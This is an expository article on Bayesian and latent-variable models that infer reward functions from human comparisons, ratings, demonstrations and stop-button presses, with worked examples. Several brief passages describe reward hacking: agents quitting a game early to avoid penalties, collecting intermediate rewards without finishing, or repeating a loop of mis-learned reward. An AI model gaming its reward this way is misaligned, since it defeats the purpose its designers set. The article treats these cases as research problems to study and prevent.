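# Latent-variable models for inferring reward functions from human feedback

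## Rewards as hidden variables

A latent-variable model of reward is a statistical model that uses people's feedback to infer what they want. The feedback might be a choice between two answers, a rating, a demonstration of a task or the press of a stop button. It is noisy evidence about a reward function, which scores states, actions or responses by how much people want them. Nobody observes the reward function, so it is a latent, or hidden, variable, meaning a quantity that influences the data but never appears in them. The model specifies how the hidden reward would give rise to feedback, and inference uses this relationship to estimate the reward from observed feedback.

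### Rewards, returns, policies and Q-values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. An agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, to the return.

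A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. The optimal Q-value is the Q-value when that policy is the best one available. A robot that crosses the kitchen to reach the coffee machine may earn no reward for the walk, but the walk has a high Q-value because it leads to the reward for getting coffee.

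In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat a language model's prompt as the state and its whole response as the action, and note that many methods handle each prompt separately. In those methods, the reward is just a score for a response to a prompt, with no later rewards to add.

### Why people supply the reward

An engineer can write down the reward for a board game, such as one point for a win, but the reward for most tasks can't be written down so easily. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be some function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one. A rough substitute is risky because a learning system maximises the formula as written. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases in which agents quit a game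 early to avoid negative rewards, or collected intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task.

People can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they cannot write a reward function for it. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they had no obvious reward to program.

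### One best guess

Christiano and colleagues turned those choices into a reward function by treating the reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". This is already a latent-variable model, and it became the usual second stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. As Liu and colleagues describe RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model while keeping it close to its starting point.

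The fitting step needs a likelihood model, a rule giving the probability of each possible answer for any given reward. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards. Maximum-likelihood training then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The result is a point estimate, which assigns one score to each response without measuring how strongly the data support it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring this uncertainty, attributes it to training on a finite dataset drawn from the vast domain of natural language. A response unlike any the annotators saw still gets a score, with no indication that the score may be less reliable.

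Demonstrations show most clearly how much a single estimate of the reward can leave out. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a small problem in which an expert keeps choosing an action that leads, by chance, to one of three states. The expert may value the first, second, or third state. All three explanations are reasonable, so an algorithm that returns only one discards the other two without evidence. The paper's method instead returns a probability distribution over reward functions.

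### Bayes' rule for a reward

Write R for the reward function and D for the feedback. The prior p(R) is the distribution over reward functions before anyone looks at the feedback, and the posterior p(R | D) is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | R′) p(R′) dR′

The term p(D | R) is the likelihood. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the probability of the feedback averaged over the prior over reward functions.

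With only two candidate rewards, the inference can be done by hand. Suppose option A is worth 2 more than option B under the first reward and 1 less under the second, and the two rewards start out equally probable. Two answers then favor A and one favors B. The Bradley–Terry model converts each difference in worth into a probability of choosing A. Multiplying the probabilities of the three answers under each reward, then scaling the two products to sum to 1, gives the posterior probability of each reward.

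| Candidate | Prior | Probability of choosing A | Likelihood of the three answers | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead by 2 | 0.5 | 0.8808 | 0.8808² × 0.1192 = 0.0925 | 0.64 |
| A behind by 1 | 0.5 | 0.2689 | 0.2689² × 0.7311 = 0.0529 | 0.36 |

The evidence is 0.5 × 0.0925 + 0.5 × 0.0529 = 0.0727, and its natural logarithm is about −2.62. The first candidate's posterior probability is 0.5 × 0.0925 / 0.0727, or about 0.64.

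Maximum likelihood, restricted to the same two candidates, would pick the first and predict a choice of A next time with probability 0.88. Averaging over the posterior uses both candidates and gives 0.66, which is much more sensible after three answers that split two to one.

For some purposes, the spread of the posterior doesn't matter. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward also minimizes expected loss. This is because a fixed policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. Here the mean advantage of A is 0.64 × 2 − 0.36 × 1, or about 0.9, so a person who cares only about the average outcome should choose A.

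The spread earns its keep elsewhere. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to two uses: it marks the situations about which the demonstrations reveal nothing, which can direct further data collection, and it allows cautious behaviour where mistakes are costly, as in medicine. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula for the caution. When the reward distribution is a bell curve, they score a response by its mean reward minus its variance divided by twice a coefficient, which they borrow from the penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Set B's reward to 0 in the example, so that all the uncertainty sits on A, and set the coefficient to 1. A then has mean 0.91 and variance 2.08, and its cautious score is 0.91 − 1.04 = −0.13. The cautious rule chooses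 B. (Two candidates do not make a bell curve, but the general version of the formula gives −0.07 and the same choice.)

### Why the denominator is hard, and what to do about it

With two candidate reward functions, the evidence is a sum of two terms. If the reward can take ten values in each of a hundred states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the sum has a term for each. Because a return adds up rewards from many states, this sum generally does not split into small, separate parts. When rewards vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no closed form.

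Demonstrations make inference harder, because what a competent person does depends on Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar explain that scoring one candidate reward against the demonstrations therefore requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which can take hours with neural networks. A sampling method has to do this thousands of times. Ramachandran and Amir used such a method successfully on small problems. It takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and needs only the ratio of two posterior densities at each step, so the evidence cancels.

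Variational inference replaces the sampling with optimisation. One picks a manageable family of distributions q(R), bell curves for instance, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, the average under q of log q(R) − log p(R | D), which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. At first sight this is no help, because the posterior contains the evidence that nobody can compute. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, show the way round in a few lines. Write E for an average under q and start from the definition:

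KL(q ‖ posterior) = E[log q(R)] − E[log p(R | D)]

Bayes' rule says that log p(R | D) = log p(D | R) + log p(R) − log p(D). Substituting this and collecting the terms that contain the prior gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log p(D | R)] + log p(D)

and moving the terms around gives

log p(D) = { E[log p(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ prior) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can never exceed the log-evidence, because the last term, the divergence of q from the posterior, is never negative. The ELBO depends only on the likelihood, the prior and q. Since the log-evidence does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The first part of the ELBO is higher when q favours rewards that explain the feedback, and the second part penalises q for moving away from the prior.

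The two-candidate example confirms the identity. If q puts probability 0.5 on each candidate, it matches the prior, so the second part of the ELBO is zero. The ELBO is then the average of the candidates' log-likelihoods, −2.38 and −2.94, which is −2.66. This is 0.039 below the log-evidence of −2.62. The divergence from q to the posterior is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.636) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.364) = −0.120 + 0.159, which is also 0.039. Moving q to the true posterior closes the gap. Putting all of q on the first candidate, as a point estimate does, gives an ELBO of −2.38 − 0.69 = −3.07. This is well below the −2.66 from the 50–50 split, even though that split ignores the data.

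Variational inference sacrifices some accuracy. Blei and colleagues note that sampling becomes exact if it runs long enough, whereas variational inference has no such guarantee and generally underestimates the variance of the posterior. Understating uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants the posterior in order to be cautious. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival to Chan and van der Schaar's variational method, reports that the older method's posterior matches the true one poorly even on a simple gridworld, a toy environment of squares.

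### Encoders, decoders and sampling

Fitting a separate q to every data point would be slow. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) instead trains a single neural network, the encoder, to map any data point to a distribution over its latent variable. A second network, the decoder, maps a value of the latent variable to a distribution over the data. Researchers call this use of a shared encoder amortised inference, because the computation needed to train it is spread over every later use.

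In reward learning, the encoder might take a state and an action and return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the reward. The decoder predicts what the person did. For example, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward encoder with a different likelihood model for each kind of feedback, and trains the whole system on one ELBO.

Training adjusts the parameters in whichever direction raises the ELBO, but a reward drawn directly from a random generator has no slope with respect to μ and σ. Kingma and Welling's reparameterisation trick solves this by first drawing noise ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then computing the reward as R = μ + σε. If μ is 0.5, σ is 2 and ε is −0.3, then R is −0.1. With ε held fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises R by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers R by 0.003. Because these slopes can be computed, the training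 signal can pass through the sample to the encoder.

### Three ways to be wrong

A posterior can come out of all this looking respectable and still mislead, for reasons that have little to do with one another.

A hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from a correct model would determine it. Comparisons do not determine the level of a reward. Adding 5 to the score of every response leaves each difference the same, so the likelihood does not change, as Liu and colleagues point out. The level does not matter for ranking responses, but it can change what a cautious rule chooses. The cautious rule chose B above because the example fixed B's reward at 0 and left the uncertainty on A. If A is fixed at 0 instead, B has a mean of −0.91, the same variance of 2.08 and a cautious score of −1.95, so the rule chooses A even though the data are the same. *RewardUQ* recommends a training term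 that centres rewards near zero, because an arbitrary constant can otherwise inflate the apparent uncertainty.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the likelihood model and the way people respond. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become very rare once one option is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought raters make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer, and assumed a 10% chance of a random reply. Suppose they were right and the true reward gap between two clips is 6. Raters then choose the worse clip about 5% of the time, while the plain model predicts 0.25%. Fitted to unlimited answers about that pair, the plain model would estimate a gap of about 2.9. More data would narrow the posterior around this wrong value, creating false confidence in it.

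Calibration is agreement between stated and actual uncertainty. If a model gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred in each of a hundred comparisons, raters should choose that answer in about eighty. Researchers can check this on held-out choices by grouping predictions of similar confidence and counting how often raters chose the predicted answer. Checking the inferred rewards themselves requires a simulation, because the true rewards are otherwise unknown.

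### What is the hidden variable?

Researchers can apply Bayes' rule to any hidden quantity, but they disagree about which one to infer from human feedback. In the example, researchers who choose different quantities explain the vote for B differently.

Ramachandran and Amir, Chan and van der Schaar, and Baur and colleagues all treat the hidden variable as one reward function behind all the feedback. If most people prefer response A to response B, their models treat a vote for B as noise. Poddar and colleagues (2024), whose work Baur and colleagues distinguish from their own, model how rewards vary between users, so the person who chose B may want something different. A third group of models assigns each response a distribution over rewards. *RewardUQ* lists several that predict a mean and a variance for each response. These models attribute the split vote to variance in A's reward, regardless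 of who voted for which response.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model in which each response activates a few hidden factors, and a shared set of weights turns those factors into a score. On this view, the two votes for A might partly reflect a superficial factor such as length, which the model should learn to discount.

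If three hundred people chose between A and B and split two to one for A, their answers would not show whether they share one reward and answer noisily or have different preferences. An unconstrained model with one shared reward would estimate A's reward to be about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than B's, with little uncertainty. That estimate would not describe anyone in the group if two hundred of them strongly preferred A and the other hundred strongly preferred B.

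## From hidden reward to observed response

Researchers need a likelihood model to connect any hidden quantity they infer to what people do. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the oldest one for comparisons in 1927. In his model, each option has a fixed worth but makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and people pick the option that makes the better impression at that moment.

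### Choosing under noise

In what economists call a random-utility model, option A makes an impression equal to its reward r_A plus noise, option B makes an impression equal to its reward r_B plus separate noise, and the person chooses the option with the larger impression. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the noise allows one person to answer the same question differently on two occasions.

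Thurstone's noise follows a normal distribution. If it has standard deviation s for both options, the difference between the two impressions is also normal, with mean r_A − r_B and variance 2s². Hence

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the general form, in which each option has its own variance and the two variances add.

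The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different distribution, the Gumbel, which is lopsided with a long tail towards high values. A standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Let d be the reward gap r_A − r_B. If A's noise happens to be x, A wins when B's noise is below x + d. Averaging over x gives

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−e^(−(x+d))) · e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) dx

The first factor is the chance that B's noise is low enough, and the rest is the density of A's noise. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the logistic function of d, so the log-odds of choosing A are d. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

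In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an axiom about choices among many options: the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Choice probabilities must then be proportional to some positive score for each option. Writing the score as exp(r) gives

P(i) = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

McFadden's 1972 working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, published as a book chapter in 1974, connected this formula to people who maximise a utility with Gumbel noise. The formula became the standard tool for studying choices such as how to travel to work. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), with normal noise there is no such formula and Luce's axiom fails.

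The axiom is a strong assumption. Suppose a rater is equally likely to choose either of two answers, and someone adds a copy of the second answer with one comma moved. The formula now gives each answer a probability of one third, but a real rater would probably still choose the first answer about half the time.

The two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart when the reward gap is moderate. If the noise has the same variance in both models, a gap of 2 means the better option wins 88% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 86% under Thurstone. With a gap of 6, however, the worse option wins 0.25% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.05% under Thurstone, so a single surprising answer moves Thurstone's estimate further. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) lists several other link functions, but describes these two as often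 the most accurate when options are close in worth.

Raters may also be more or less consistent than standard Gumbel noise implies. Dividing the noise by an inverse temperature β changes the comparison formula to 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater almost always chooses the better option. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which works with a noise scale equal to 1/β, shows that binary choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap d. A gap of 2 with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1 with β = 2. With comparisons alone, researchers can therefore set β to 1 and rescale the reward to compensate. When they infer one reward from two kinds of feedback, the ratio of the two β values affects how much weight each kind gets.

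### Demonstrations, ratings and stops

For comparisons, Baur and colleagues use the β version of Bradley–Terry, replacing r_A and r_B with the returns of two trajectories. Each of their other three kinds of feedback requires its own formula.

For demonstrations they follow Ramachandran and Amir in assuming Boltzmann rationality. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

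where Q\* is the optimal Q-value under reward R. Multiplying these probabilities over every step gives the likelihood of the demonstration. Suppose that stepping towards the coffee machine has a Q-value of 5, waiting has 4 and leaving the kitchen has 1. With β = 1 the demonstrator steps forward 72% of the time, waits 27% of the time and leaves 1% of the time. With β = 3 the figures are 95%, 5% and almost zero.

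Ratings work like exam marks with grade boundaries. The rater forms a noisy impression of the trajectory's return R(ξ) and reports the band in which it falls. The boundaries are cutpoints ψ_1 < ψ_2 < … < ψ_(K−1), with ψ_0 = −∞ and ψ_K = +∞ at the ends. If the noise is logistic, the probability of rating k on a K-point scale is

P(y = k | ξ, R) = F(β(ψ_k − R(ξ))) − F(β(ψ_(k−1) − R(ξ)))

where F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. Baur and colleagues omit β here, which amounts to setting it to 1. They let the gaps between cutpoints vary, because moving from three stars to four may take much more improvement than moving from two to three.

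Take trajectory A with a return of 2 and trajectory B with a return of 1, and suppose raters call a trajectory poor, fair or good, with cutpoints at 0.5 and 1.5. The comparison and rating formulas give these probabilities:

| Response | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Rates A poor / fair / good | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.01 / 0.17 / 0.82 |
| Rates B poor / fair / good | 0.38 / 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.64 / 0.18 |

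B's return lies in the middle of the "fair" band, but with β = 1 "fair" is its least likely rating, because the noise is wide compared with the band. Unlike comparisons, ratings also give some information about the reward's level relative to the cutpoints. Adding 5 to both returns would make nearly every rating "good" unless the cutpoints also rose by 5.

A stop has a time attached. Baur and colleagues measure how far each action falls short of the best one available, Δ = max_b Q\*(s, b) − Q\*(s, a), and let these shortfalls accumulate. The hazard is the probability that a supervisor who has not yet intervened does so at step τ:

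h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ_(t≤τ) ρ^(τ−t) Δ_t)

A larger λ means a less forgiving supervisor. The factor ρ (0 < ρ ≤ 1) controls how quickly old mistakes fade, and at ρ = 1 they never do. The probability of a stop at exactly step τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

Suppose a robot makes one perfect move and then two moves that each fall short by 1, with λ and ρ both at 0.5. The hazards at the three steps are 0, 0.39 and 0.53, so the supervisor stops the robot at the second step with probability 0.39, stops it at the third with probability 0.32, and lets it finish with probability 0.29. If the supervisor never intervenes, the likelihood is 0.29, so the absence of a stop is also evidence about the reward. The model does not allow for accidental stops. If every action so far was optimal under some candidate reward, the hazard is zero, and a single stop rules that candidate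 out.

### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit many kinds of feedback into a single formula. It needs a choice set C, which contains the options the person could have picked, whether or not anyone listed them. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour that the reward function can score. The person picks option c with probability

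P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ_(c′ in C) exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))])

where E averages over trajectories if an option could mean several. A comparison of two clips fits at once, because each clip is its own grounding.

The off button is harder to model as a choice because the person isn't given an explicit set of options. The choice set contains "press" and "do nothing". Jeon and colleagues ground "do nothing" in the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and "press" in the same trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still. Suppose that standing still is worth 0 and β is 1. If finishing the trajectory would be worth −4, because the robot is about to knock over a vase, the person presses with probability 0.98. If finishing would be worth 2, the probability is 0.12. One press therefore multiplies the odds of the first reward function over the second by about eight.

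Reward-rational choice can conflict with the hazard model. When rewards add up along a trajectory, the reward earned before the press is the same whether or not the supervisor presses the button, so it cancels and only future reward affects the choice. If a robot has blundered for a minute but is about to finish the job well, the hazard model gives a high probability of a stop and reward-rational choice gives a low one. Which model is more accurate presumably depends on whether supervisors press the button out of exasperation or to prevent something the robot is about to do.

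Spoken instructions can be modeled the same way. An instruction's grounding is the set of trajectories consistent with it, all equally likely. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with both walking around a pond and not moving, so a robot that takes it literally might stay where it is. Suppose the person could also have said "stay there", and that the behavior they want has a reward of 1 and any other has a reward of 0. If they want the robot to stay, "stay there" has an average reward of 1 and the warning has 0.5. If they want it to walk around the pond, "stay there" has an average reward of 0 and the warning still has 0.5. With β = 2, the person gives the warning 73% of the time if they want the robot to walk and 27% of the time if they want it to stay. The warning is therefore evidence that they want it to walk, since otherwise they would probably have said "stay there".

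Jeon and colleagues also treat praise and punishment this way. In their model, praise refers to what the robot did and punishment to what the person expected it to do, so the same performance can earn either, depending on expectations. They even count the state of a room as feedback, since a pristine carpet next to a paved path suggests that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

One argument for the exponential form starts from a person who settles for choices whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best. The exponential distribution has the maximum entropy of all distributions that meet this condition, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond it. A larger ε means a lower β.

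The choice set can affect the predicted behavior even when the reward is the same. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories, and mention a variant in which the person chooses each step by its Q-value. Suppose turning left leads to a single path worth 1, while turning right leads to three paths, each also worth 1. Choosing among whole trajectories gives the left turn a probability of one quarter, because only one of the four paths starts with it. Choosing by Q-value gives it one half, because both turns have the same value. The right turn is more likely in the first model only because more paths follow it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an implicit choice set is risky, because researchers never observe it and may guess wrong.

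### Summed reward or regret?

When people compare two short clips of behaviour, it is not obvious what they are comparing. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed partial return, the sum of rewards within each clip σ:

P(σ_1 over σ_2) = logistic(Σ r(σ_1) − Σ r(σ_2))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure it by regret:

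regret(σ) = Σ_t [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

P(σ_1 over σ_2) = logistic(regret(σ_2) − regret(σ_1))

Here V\*(s) is the Q-value of the best action in state s, so each term is the same shortfall Δ that appears in the stop hazard. An optimal clip has zero regret. Suppose the aim is to reach a goal and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the wrong turn wastes two steps and takes two more to undo. The regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the clip heading for the goal.

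Researchers already disagreed about what feedback measures before this dispute. Kaufmann and colleagues write that TAMER, an early method, treats a person's feedback as a sample of the optimal Q-value, while the later COACH treats it as a sample of the advantage. The advantage is how much better an action is than the current policy's usual behaviour.

#### What each model can recover

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips would lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the two reward functions differ. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only optimal clips achieve it, so the top-ranked clips show every optimal action in every state. The proof works with or without noise, as long as people choose the clip with lower regret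 more than half the time and split evenly on ties.

Partial return fails this test in a simple gamble. A safe action yields 0, while a risky action yields either a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, so a person should take it, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so a person should decline. Someone who always prefers the larger partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers cannot show whether the prize is 11 or 9. Under the regret model, both risky clips rank above the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip in which the person loses, while the safe clip ranks first when the prize is 9.

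In this example, noise makes it possible in principle to distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9 under partial return. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, people would choose the safe clip over the winning clip about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11 and about once in 8,100 if it were 9, but no realistic study could rely on that difference.

Knox and colleagues describe another failure that noise does not fix. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, but in a task that ends at a goal, that constant can change which behavior is optimal. If the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, it becomes best never to reach the goal. Preferences under the regret model do reflect this change, because it alters which actions are optimal.

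#### What people did

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. The workers learned these dollar amounts, practised driving and then compared pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

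On held-out comparisons, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the partial return model had 0.62, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return. Neither model predicts individual choices precisely. Pairs with the same difference in partial return are more telling, because people still tended to favour the clip that did more to improve the van's position.

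The gap also affected the learned behaviour. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal driver more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had gathered some of the comparisons specifically to help partial return, which did worse than random driving without them. These results come from one simple game whose rewards the researchers had taught to the players, so they are good evidence against partial return in that setting and weaker evidence about people in general.

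The regret model also takes more computation to fit, because it requires the optimal values under each candidate reward, while partial return is just a sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues approximated these values. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which avoids computing them by expressing regret in terms of the policy and fitting the policy directly to comparisons.

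#### Why the simpler model works anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why partial return succeeds even if people judge by regret. Fitting the partial-return formula to regret-based choices recovers the negative of each action's regret, which the system then uses as its reward. If the estimates are exact, the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so choosing the best action at each step is still optimal despite the mistake. In practice the estimates contain errors, and if the learned rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent can gain reward by repeating the loop.

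The two models make the same predictions when a chatbot gives one response to a prompt and the conversation ends there, because V\* is the same for both responses and cancels, leaving only the difference in reward. Their predictions can differ in long conversations and in tasks with many steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a training method on regret, arguing that raters judge a response against better ones they can imagine.

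#### When people are mistaken about the world

A more serious objection to the regret model is that it assumes the rater can recognise good decisions, since regret compares each action with the best one. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot on a grid that should reach some treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it heads left. A researcher who fits the regret model using the true layout would infer that the rater values something on the left.

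Marklund and Van Roy's alternative, the bootstrapped return, is the sum of rewards in the clip plus V(s_T), the rater's estimate of what will follow from the last state. The system learns r and V together, so a rater's mistaken beliefs can affect V without distorting r. They prove that the recovered r correctly ranks possible futures, under two axioms about how people's choices between clips relate to what they want in the long run. The method still works if people judge by partial return, because V can be zero everywhere, but if they judge by regret, it works only when their beliefs about the world are correct.

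In a simulation with 25 squares, their method recovered the same reward from two artificial raters with different beliefs. Because of the extra freedom, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, more than eight times as many as in Knox and colleagues' human dataset. Showing raters only pairs of clips that end in the same state speeds up learning because V then cancels.

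*SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret. It assumes that people can predict how the policy they are watching would continue, but not that they know the best policy.

#### The answer depends on the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change what people compare without changing the reward. In a version of the delivery game, they showed each clip's partial return to one group and its regret to another, with about 40 people in each. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the displayed quantity, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, in groups of ten, but only the partial-return training carried over to an unfamiliar game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in a new game was too tiring. The untrained group's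 choices were already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

Wording had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, though this could have been chance. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this to make people judge each clip by its rewards and the value of where it ended, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

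## One shared reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind an expert's behaviour. The Bayesian form assumes that the expert has one fixed reward function and aims for a posterior that accurately represents the uncertainty remaining after the demonstrations. This uncertainty is usually large, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

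The prior is defined over rewards, but the Boltzmann likelihood for demonstrations depends on optimal Q-values. Every method therefore has to relate rewards to Q-values, and how it does so largely determines its speed and how much uncertainty about the reward it retains.

### Sampling reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, so each recorded action counts as a separate piece of evidence. The researcher picks a prior to suit the task. A prior that peaks at zero suits tasks where most states have negligible rewards, while one with peaks at both extremes is better when only a few goal states matter. For a dungeon game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that ties together the rewards of neighbouring states, since an unlocked door hardly matters once the player has the treasure. This prior recovered the rewards more accurately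 than priors that treat every state separately.

Their random walk through reward functions, called PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function. If the proposal is more probable under the posterior, the walk moves to it. If it is only 0.3 times as probable, the walk moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays put, counting the current reward function again. After many steps, the visited reward functions form a sample from the posterior.

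Each proposal creates a new planning problem, because lowering the reward in one corridor can change the best route from a distant room. PolicyWalk reduces the work by storing the best policy for the current reward function. While that policy stays the best, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and take little compute to update. When another action becomes better than the policy's choice in some state, a few rounds of policy improvement usually find the new best policy.

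Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior over a suitably small range, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof does not cover infinite state spaces, as Chan and van der Schaar point out, and each step also takes more computation as the problem grows.

### Sampling Q-values instead

Going from Q-values to rewards is much easier than going from rewards to Q-values. The Bellman equation, which defines optimal Q-values, can be rearranged to give

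R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

where γ is the discount factor and E averages over the possible next states s′. Suppose that stepping towards the coffee machine has a Q-value of 5, the best action after that has a Q-value of 6, and γ is 0.9. The reward for the step is then 5 − 5.4 = −0.4. No planning is necessary, because the Q-values already contain the plan.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes a set of Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and computes the matching rewards to evaluate the prior. The prior needs a correction because a range of rewards and the matching range of Q-values can differ in size. In a task where the agent stays in one state forever, the Q-value is the reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a range of 1 in the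 reward becomes a range of 10 in the Q-value, so the probability density falls to a tenth. For larger tasks the correction is the determinant of a matrix, but Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little practical difference.

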